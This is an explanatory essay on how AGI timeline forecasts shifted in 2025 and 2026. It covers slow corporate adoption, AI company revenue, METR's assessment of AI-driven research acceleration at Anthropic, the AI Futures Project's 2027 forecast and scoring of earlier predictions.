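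OpenAI's figures are less reliable. Altman, its chief executive, forecast that the company would finish 2025 with $20 billion in annualised revenue, which usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). The forecast was unaudited. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026. Investors therefore couldn't yet compare its accounts with Anthropic's.

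Anthropic's growth doesn't contradict McKinsey's flat earnings figure, because Anthropic's revenue is a cost to its customers. A company that buys more AI in the hope of later savings will at first report lower profits. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs were already limiting their company's use of AI.

Much of Anthropic's growth also came from companies that were already using its models. The filing gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that these customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies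 by revenue. But 11,900 is only about 1% of the number of firms in the Census Bureau's survey. Even if all these customers were American, their spending could grow greatly without much effect on the share of firms that use AI.

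## Is slow corporate adoption evidence that AGI is further away?

Slow adoption is only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because companies would probably have been slow to use the AI of 2025 whether AGI was five years away or thirty. It does suggest that the models couldn't yet replace most employees, but few people with short timelines claimed they could. Forecasters could learn more from a company that gave a model all the data and authority it needed and still found that it couldn't do the job.

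### If AI could do the job, companies would hire it

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, thought America's largest companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because the models lacked basic abilities, which made it hard to get normal human work out of them. He disagreed with people who blame stodgy managers.

Patel developed the argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he argues that a model able to do their jobs would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's files and messages in minutes and learn from the other copies already working there. The company would also avoid the risk of a bad hire, because it could start another copy of a model it had already tested. Since companies hire people all the time, they would quickly spend trillions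 on such a model. They don't, so Patel concludes that no such model exists. He calls the usual explanation, that new technology takes time to spread, "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He also quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy immediately and that an AGI could do whatever they do.

Patel describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do this. But the next laboratory might prepare its slides differently, and the biologist's next small task would need another round of training. A person can learn each task without a special training project, and Patel thinks this ability is much of what employers pay for.

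Patel exaggerated the gap between AI companies' revenue and what truly capable models would earn. He put it at four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times. Wiblin says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached a combined annualised revenue of about $30 billion in 2025. Ten thousand times that is $300 trillion, far more than all knowledge workers earn. A gap of about 1,000 times fits Patel's own wage figure better.

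Even with the right number, the argument is about the models of 2025, not how soon better ones will arrive. A reader replying to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay agreed that slow adoption showed AGI wasn't here yet, but added that the more reasonable people with short timelines had never said it was.

Patel also wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he decided that jobs require more than he had realised, and he expects to find further gaps. People who forecast AGI from benchmark scores may also be underestimating what jobs require.

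### The factories that waited for electricity

Companies can also be slow to use a technology that already works. Edison introduced his light bulb in 1879, and power stations opened in New York and London in 1881. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian David (1990) observed that 1900 was as far from these events as 1990 was from the first microprocessor. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* summarises his argument that by 1900 there was still little sign of electricity making business more efficient. In an earlier version of the paper, David (1989) wrote that people at the time might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

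Before electrification, factories were designed around steam or water power, which drove the machines through shafts and belts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers switched between 1880 and 1930 to electric motors that drove individual machines, which let them produce more with the same labour and capital. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, American factory productivity didn't soar until the 1920s, after owners had worked out how to use the motors well. That was about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

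An observer in 1900 who judged electricity by its weak results would have badly underestimated it. But the technology and the economy around it did cause some of the delay. The BBC adds that by the 1920s mains electricity had become cheaper and more reliable, and new limits on immigration had made American workers more expensive, which gave factory owners more reason to buy it. David warned against taking the comparison between dynamos and computers very literally.

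Patel's comparison with hiring also suggests that electrification is a better guide to how companies adopt tools than to how they would adopt artificial workers. Factory owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors, while an AGI could learn how a company works and fit in, as a new employee does. But the models of 2025 were still tools, so a delay like the one in electrification could explain much of their slow adoption.

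The hiring comparison has limits too. Even a skilled surgeon who moves abroad usually needs a new licence before operating. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) mentions air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. An AI that could do a controller's job perfectly would face the same institutional barriers.

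Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, but their argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that the economic transformation will take decades because AI methods, applications and adoption develop on different timescales. Narayanan's slides of the same title give language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations may have to restructure or even get the law changed.

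In the later guide, the two say that AI's effects would be gradual even if its abilities kept growing rapidly. They were therefore puzzled when interest in their essay surged after GPT-5's release. They thought neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough the next day should affect whether people agreed with them.

One of their examples shows how habits can delay adoption even when the technology is ready. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Some users may have lacked access or had no question that needed a reasoning model, but that seems unlikely to be true of nearly everyone. Doctors' use of chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis also barely grew, from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. It is less clear that habit was the reason in this case, because doctors may have doubted the answers.

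If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, adoption would be slow whether AGI was near or far, so forecasters couldn't treat slow adoption as evidence that AGI is further away. They don't forecast a date for AGI, and they think people might not recognise it even after someone has built it.

### A route that bypasses most companies

AGI might also arrive without much adoption outside the AI industry. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the Automated Coder is still a milestone inside a single AI company. A company could reach it and go on to automate the rest of its research while banks and hospitals were still deciding who could see their data.

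Patel doubts this route because AI companies also train their models to make PowerPoint slides and build financial models in Excel, skills an automated AI researcher wouldn't need. The reader who replied to him thought OpenAI more likely wanted specialised products for customers who pay well. A company could want that and still expect to automate its research soon, since it needs revenue in the meantime.

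The disagreement is partly about how many skills AI research requires. Wiblin says nobody knows whether AI must match a company's best researchers at everything they do, or whether huge numbers of fast AI workers could succeed with weaker judgement. AI's failures in ordinary offices are evidence about its ability to do research if research requires broad judgement, but a supermarket chain's trouble with AI is almost irrelevant if a narrower set of skills is enough.

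Slow adoption could still delay AGI by reducing AI companies' revenue, even if it were no evidence of what the models could do. Wiblin estimates that the industry is investing about $600 billion in 2026, mainly in data centres, and would need roughly that much revenue each year to give investors a good return. If customers stopped buying, companies could afford fewer chips, and AGI would probably arrive later.

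### How much should a failed pilot move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, then reads a survey finding that most corporate AI pilots in 2025 failed. The effect on the forecast depends on how likely that result was if AGI will arrive by then, compared with how likely it was if AGI won't.

The following likelihoods are invented. If AGI will arrive by 2030, the forecaster thinks there was an 80% chance that most pilots would fail, because neither the models nor the companies were ready in 2025. If AGI will arrive later, the chance was 90%. The calculation is:

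- AGI by 2030: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- AGI later or never: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- new chance of AGI by 2030: 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.63) = 28%

The forecast falls by only two percentage points. Nine more such surveys would add little evidence, because they would cover the same models in companies with similar legal and technical problems. A forecaster who treated all ten as independent evidence would mistakenly lower the forecast to 12%.

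A researcher could instead study only companies that have solved those problems, where the model can see the data, the lawyers have approved its use, and managers have reorganised the work around it. If the model still can't do the job, those problems are no longer a good explanation. The table gives invented likelihoods for both kinds of study, again starting from a 30% chance of AGI by 2030.

| Finding in 2025 | Likelihood if AGI arrives by 2030 | Likelihood if it arrives later or never | New chance of AGI by 2030 |
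|---|---|---|---|
| Most pilots fail | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| Most pilots succeed | 20% | 10% | 46% |
| AI still fails after integration problems are solved | 40% | 80% | 18% |
| AI succeeds after integration problems are solved | 60% | 20% | 56% |

A failure in the second kind of study lowers the forecast about five times as much as a failure in the first.

Patel's hiring argument doesn't show that 80% is too high in the first row, because it is about how companies would treat an AGI that already existed, and AGI could arrive in 2030 even if models were poor in 2025. Failed pilots would be much stronger evidence against AGI in 2026, because a model on the verge of AGI should already have been able to do many of those jobs.

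A few real cases come closer to the second kind of study. In one, Patel tested AI on his own podcast. He was keen to use it and had no legal department to persuade, but he still needed his human editors.

Wiblin describes two more cases from 2026. The company Andon Labs gave an AI almost complete control of a shop in San Francisco. The AI handled daily operations fairly well but almost entirely neglected long-term strategy, and the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. Rent accounted for much of the drop, and new businesses run by people often lose money too. In AA-Briefcase, a test that gives models thousands of messy files and a month's work in fields such as product management, Claude Fable 5 completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

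Slow-moving management can't explain these failures, so they are better evidence for later AGI than the low share of firms using AI, although there are few of them and the tasks are unusually demanding. Wiblin says AI's poor performance at messy real-world work is the only evidence from 2026 that moved him towards a later date.

### Who cited slow adoption?

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all explained their 2025 revisions, which are the best-documented lengthenings, and none gave slow corporate adoption as a main reason. Lifland came closest in July, when he cited evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down, but that evidence is about how useful the tools are, not how many companies buy them. Kokotajlo's February argument about benchmarks and real work was also about what AI could do.

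Patel, too, was reacting mainly to his own tests when he lengthened his timelines. His December essay relied more on weak demand, but it didn't clearly move his date. He wrote that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. That would be 2030 to 2035, a range that includes 2032, his even-odds date in June.

In January 2026, Wiblin listed the growing gap between impressive demonstrations and AI's modest effect on workplaces among the reasons that people had moved their dates later. But he was describing the general mood and didn't name a forecaster who had changed a date because of the gap. In the Irish Examiner, Malcolm Murray spoke of "enormous inertia in the real world", but he said it would delay "complete societal change", which could take years even if AGI arrived on time.

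### Does the revenue growth of 2026 reverse the argument?

If low spending on AI is evidence that it lacks abilities, a surge in spending is evidence that it has gained some. This applies most directly to Patel, who used revenue as his measure. In December 2025 he expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without reaching AGI. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for more than $200 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. If they get there, they will have reached Patel's figure about three years early, and by his own reasoning he should move his dates earlier.

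He doesn't have to abandon the argument, because $200 billion is only about 1% of what knowledge workers earn, even at a low estimate of $20 trillion. He had also excluded coding from his claim that AI provided little value, and coding agents set off the boom of 2026. If most of the new revenue comes from programmers, it is weaker evidence against his view of other jobs.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Patel assumes that companies would pay trillions for AGI, but competition could push the price far below human wages. One commenter on the 2026 forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* valued all knowledge work at $35 trillion a year, citing an AI's estimate. If AI cost about 3% as much as human work, as Redwood Research found on METR's tasks, it could do all of that work and bring in only about $1 trillion a year. The commenter thought that revenue of $1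 trillion to $3 trillion a year, still growing strongly, would be fairly strong evidence of AGI.

Another commenter objected to using revenue growth as evidence of AGI at all. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion. Six more years at that rate would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the size of the world economy. Only something like AGI could produce that much revenue, but the growth so far doesn't show that it will continue, and a very useful product could earn a lot of money without leading to AGI. This is a good argument against extrapolating the growth, but it doesn't rule out a modest update from the revenue companies have already earned, which shows that customers find AI more useful than they did a year ago.

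Narayanan and Kapoor never treated slow adoption as a sign of weak models, so they have no AGI date to bring forward. But the growth in AI revenue does count against their separate claim that AI is spreading slowly. They argue for judging its spread by how much people use AI and for what, not by how many have access to it. Spending reflects the amount of use better than a count of users does. However, the share of firms using AI has grown much more slowly than revenue, which supports their claim.

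Wiblin did change his mind as the argument requires. In July he listed revenue growth among five reasons to expect AGI sooner, and moved his own timeline about a year earlier on the evidence of 2026 as a whole. He had already pointed out in January that forecasters with high hopes for AI had underestimated its 2025 revenue. They expected the leading companies to reach $16 billion, little more than half the actual figure. Spending on AI was therefore already far above these forecasts while people were citing its modest effect on workplaces as a reason for later dates.

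## Did the longer dates hold up in 2026?

The longer dates mostly did not hold up. Kokotajlo and Lifland dropped the later dates from their December 2025 model after about three months, and by August 2026 both had roughly returned to the forecasts they held when *AI 2027* came out. In November, they and their colleagues moved their forecasts even earlier. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make a company's human researchers obsolete, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

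| When | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding | Lifland's median for automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The 2025 dates are for the superhuman coder and the others are for the Automated Coder, which is easier to build, so the two men's forecasts hadn't moved back quite as close to their 2025 dates as the table suggests. Nobody can check their new dates yet, but some forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, and more of them underestimated progress than overestimated it.

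### The coding agents of late 2025

Programmers changed their minds first. According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of people who used Claude Opus 4.5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported in December 2025 that it could do significant projects on its own. Some posted whole games and apps it had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. Wiblin was then finishing his January explanation of why timelines had lengthened, which he later said might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

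He attributes the jump to models improving at the usual rate until they made few enough mistakes to be worth using. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 61%. A fairly small improvement per step can therefore make a useless agent useful without any break in the benchmark trend.

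Karpathy is the best-known convert. In October he had called AI agents "slop". Two months later he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Wiblin describes this as a complete reversal, and Karpathy did reverse his view of the tools. But his October forecast of a decade was for an agent that a company could employ like an intern. His later statement shows that coding agents improved faster than an expert expected, but it gives no new date, so it doesn't show how far he moved his AGI forecast.

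In January, Wiblin said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI research were fully automated in 2027, but he thought 2028 was imaginable and 2029 or 2030 plausible. By July he had moved each category a year earlier, making 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. He thought a shift of about a year was typical of the people he reads. He still saw a real chance that AGI would take until the mid-2030s.

Greenblatt also moved his forecast earlier. Responding to the AI Futures Project's April update, he gave a median of about early 2031 for the full automation of AI research, roughly two years earlier than in August 2025. He soon added that, after more thought, his dates were slightly later again. In 2025 he had expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for two years. That has already proved too cautious, as the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at about four months by April.

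### The April and August updates

That faster doubling time was the main measured reason for the AI Futures Project's April change. In December, Kokotajlo and Lifland both assumed that time horizons double every five and a half months. METR then revised its set of tasks, and newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half.

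Kokotajlo also changed his view of what an Automated Coder would need. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. On a steady four-month trend, that saves

log₂(3) × 4 = 6.3 months,

which is more than a third of his whole move. So a good part of the April shortening came from his judgement of one model, not from a measurement.

By August the project had found a method it liked better, based on coding uplift, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* sets out. The project takes the part of the uplift above 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was then 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

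log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 = 21 months, or May 2028.

The starting value is uncertain. METR's February trial had measured an uplift of at most about 1.2, though METR thought that figure was too low. If the true value in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months, putting the Automated Coder in May 2029. The growth rate is uncertain too. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthened this to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview had been above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

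The project combined this method with two others, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue. Its forecasters were encouraged that all three gave similar dates, but they still disagreed widely about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070.

### What METR found at Anthropic

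The much bigger change came after METR published its report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

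METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
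| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR offered two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports another of METR's caveats, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

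The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. Wiblin read them that way in July and said that another speed-up in Anthropic's next release would be a big deal. That reading no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

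METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Ruling out computation doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible, since Anthropic could have hired better researchers or happened to have several good ideas.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these quick answers very weak evidence. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's programmers were producing eight times as much code as they had before coding agents, but the company said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

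Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued in July that the code figure still implied a large uplift for Anthropic's researchers. Every standard economic model he tried put the uplift from coding agents alone above 2, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The argument depends on that assumption, because an agent that writes three lines where a person would write one produces more code without getting more done.

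METR's strongest evidence may not be public. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove anything confidential, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

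Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public was given the conclusion without the evidence. He points to Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

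Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may have had reasons to appear to be moving fast. But METR's conclusion was stronger than the company's published claim. According to Zvi, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That makes wishful thinking by METR an unlikely explanation, though the data, which outsiders haven't seen, could still contain an error.

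### The forecast for 2027

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published their new dates. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 = 1.74). They estimated that this put the real AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

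The project stresses that a factor of 1.7 for overall progress is much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose half of a company's progress comes from larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. The other half must then go 2.4 times as fast:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2.4) = 1.7

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If doubling their productivity makes this half go only √2 times as fast (41% faster), they have to become 2.4² ≈ 5.8 times as productive to make it go 2.4 times as fast.

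The group estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress until AI's research taste is good enough | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
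| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that AI's improvements to its own software feed on themselves | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027. They give TED-AI, their working definition of AGI, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

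The agreement between the methods is less reassuring because several of them use data from a single company, and the group calls METR's report the biggest single influence on its dates. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of these dates would move later. The group also admits that staff reports may be too optimistic.

The February 2027 date deserves particular caution. The group got it by discarding every simulated future in which AI was not yet speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which removed at least 96% of the futures in Kokotajlo's case. When a model gives present conditions such a low probability, the few simulations that match them may predict the next few months poorly. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. The group was still trying to work out where its model had gone wrong. It warned that it had published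 quickly and might have made errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

Zvi thought that people who changed their forecasts a great deal because of METR's report were probably right to do so, but that the change showed they had made a mistake earlier. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

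### How the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 scored

Epoch AI reviewed the AI Digest survey, whose respondents had predicted at the turn of 2025 where various measures would stand at the end of that year. It compared the median prediction with the result:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
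| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

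The forecasters did well on benchmarks. They were nearly exact on two, somewhat too optimistic about one, and too cautious about the other two. Their biggest miss was revenue, partly because they started from an out-of-date figure. But Epoch AI calculated that even with the right figure, those who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

These results show no sign of a slowdown during the period when other forecasters were moving their AGI dates later, but they can't establish who was right about AGI. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and this group predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected such machines later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks benchmarks leave out most of what matters.

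The *AI 2027* authors graded their own scenario by comparing the speed of real events with the speed of the story. In April 2026 they put reality at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. The figures are easiest to understand as delays. If the scenario puts an event 24 months after its publication in April 2025, the event should really happen at these times:

| Pace | Months needed | Date |
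|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | April 2027 |
| 90% | 24 ÷ 0.9 = 27 | July 2027 |
| 70% | 24 ÷ 0.7 = 34 | February 2028 |
| 65% | 24 ÷ 0.65 = 37 | May 2028 |

So the scenario had been too fast by months rather than years. The November claim that reality was five months ahead of it doesn't contradict this, because that claim concerns only how much AI was accelerating AI research, while the grades cover many kinds of prediction. The scenario's authors graded their own predictions.

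In October 2026, Todd scored a wider set of forecasts, including his own. Since August 2025 he had been a member of the LEAP forecasting panel, which supplied several of these:

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
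| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Possibly September 2026, if the proof survives checking |

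Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and he thinks anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Of his own five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. One of the three, a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026, may still prove too high.

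He blames his errors mainly on not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. That was reasonable at the time, and anyone who lengthened an AGI timeline because they expected a return to the old trend made the same mistake.

Most of the measures in these reviews are benchmarks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have a large effect on employment or GDP by now. The results are therefore strong evidence against the view that AI progress was stalling in 2025, but much weaker evidence against arguments that AGI will come later because AI struggles with messy work or because chips will be in short supply after 2030.

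### What could still make the later dates right

METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. METR warned that it could be overstating the acceleration, because progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

AI was still poor at those in mid-2026. Besides the struggling café and shop, Wiblin describes the AI Village, where several models run real projects together. The models raised $2,000 for charity, held an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended, and found 98 subscribers for a newsletter. Unlike earlier models, they no longer lose track of what they are doing, but they plan too much and get little done.

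Even in software, a long time horizon can overstate what a model can do. METR's rule of thumb is that a model that succeeds on half the tasks of a given length always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Giving it more attempts helps only with the middle third. METR also measures task length by timing people who have never seen the code, and Wiblin suggests that someone who knew it well might in some cases need only a tenth of the time.

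Forecasters also disagree about whether AI's help with AI research will keep accelerating progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. A new training method can raise the rate of progress once without starting a feedback loop.

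Around the same time, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun. He thought other explanations were more likely, such as the larger size of Mythos. By November, he had extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

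Wiblin's doubts are about what happens after automation. He says Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. A researcher told Wiblin that some of his own PhD work, which took a year a decade ago, would now take an afternoon thanks to better shared software. Yet AI as a whole had advanced at a roughly constant rate over that decade because the remaining problems had become harder. If that pattern continues, a company may need ever more productive researchers just to maintain its current pace.

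Anthropic also has some evidence of how good AI's research judgement was before the latest models. In cases where its researchers believed they had chosen the wrong direction, Mythos suggested a better one 64% of the time, compared with only 20% in cases where they were happy with their choice. AI systems judged the answers in both sets of cases.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress in the following 12 months. But it said it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion, so people who expect a chip shortage to slow progress can't see why METR didn't.

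A pause could also delay AGI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and its forecast for 2027 applies only if neither happens. If companies pause and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the later dates forecast in 2025 may prove right even if the technical reasons for them were wrong.

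## How can a real change in forecasts be told from noise?

A forecast of AGI can move later because the forecaster has learned something about AI. It can also move because another year has passed without AGI, because the forecaster has switched to a different forecasting model or question, or because different people are answering. A change in mood can also move it, if forecasters respond more to the tone of the news than to its content.

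By the tests below, Greenblatt's revision in August 2025 was mainly a response to news about AI, and the AI Futures Project's revision that December was mainly a correction of its own model. The passing of time could account for more than half of the 2025 move on Metaculus. The 2021 lengthening on Metaculus looks most like noise.

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| News about AI | Ask what the forecaster expected beforehand, and whether events differed from it |
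| Time passing | Work out where the old forecast would stand today if there had been no news |
| A new model or question | Run the old and new models on the same data, and compare dates only for the same milestone |
| New forecasters | Follow the people who answered both times |
| A swing of mood | Compare the forecasts with measurements of AI progress, and check whether they move more than the forecasters' growing certainty justifies |

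### What happens when a year passes without news

Let F(t) be the probability that a forecaster originally gave to AGI arriving by time t. If that time passes without AGI, the forecaster has to spread the full 100% over the remaining dates. The new median is the date at which the old cumulative probability was

F(t) + (1 − F(t)) ÷ 2.

Suppose the forecaster had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the past year, and it didn't arrive. The new median is then the old 52.5% date, since 5 + (95 ÷ 2) = 52.5. If the forecaster gave about 7% to each year around the old median, the extra 2.5 points take 2.5 ÷ 7 = 0.36 years. The median therefore moves about four months later in a year with no other news.

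If a forecaster always gives AGI the same chance of arriving in the coming year, provided it hasn't arrived already, the median wait stays the same, so their median date moves a full year later with each year that passes without AGI. The date can move even faster for someone who thinks AGI will arrive either soon or after a long delay.

In the year to January 2026, the Metaculus median moved 28 months later by Wiblin's count, and Kokotajlo's moved about three and a half years. Both moves are much larger than the 12 months that a constant yearly chance would produce. But Metaculus users weren't assuming a constant chance. In February 2025 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, only 20 months away, while the 25% after their median covered the eight years from April 2030 to April 2038. If they had spread the probability evenly within each of those periods, and revised their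 forecasts only to allow for the time that had passed, their median would have moved like this:

| Date | Median with no news | Actual median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2025 | May 2031 | July 2032 | 14 months later |
| 30 October 2025 | December 2031 | June 2033 | 18 months later |
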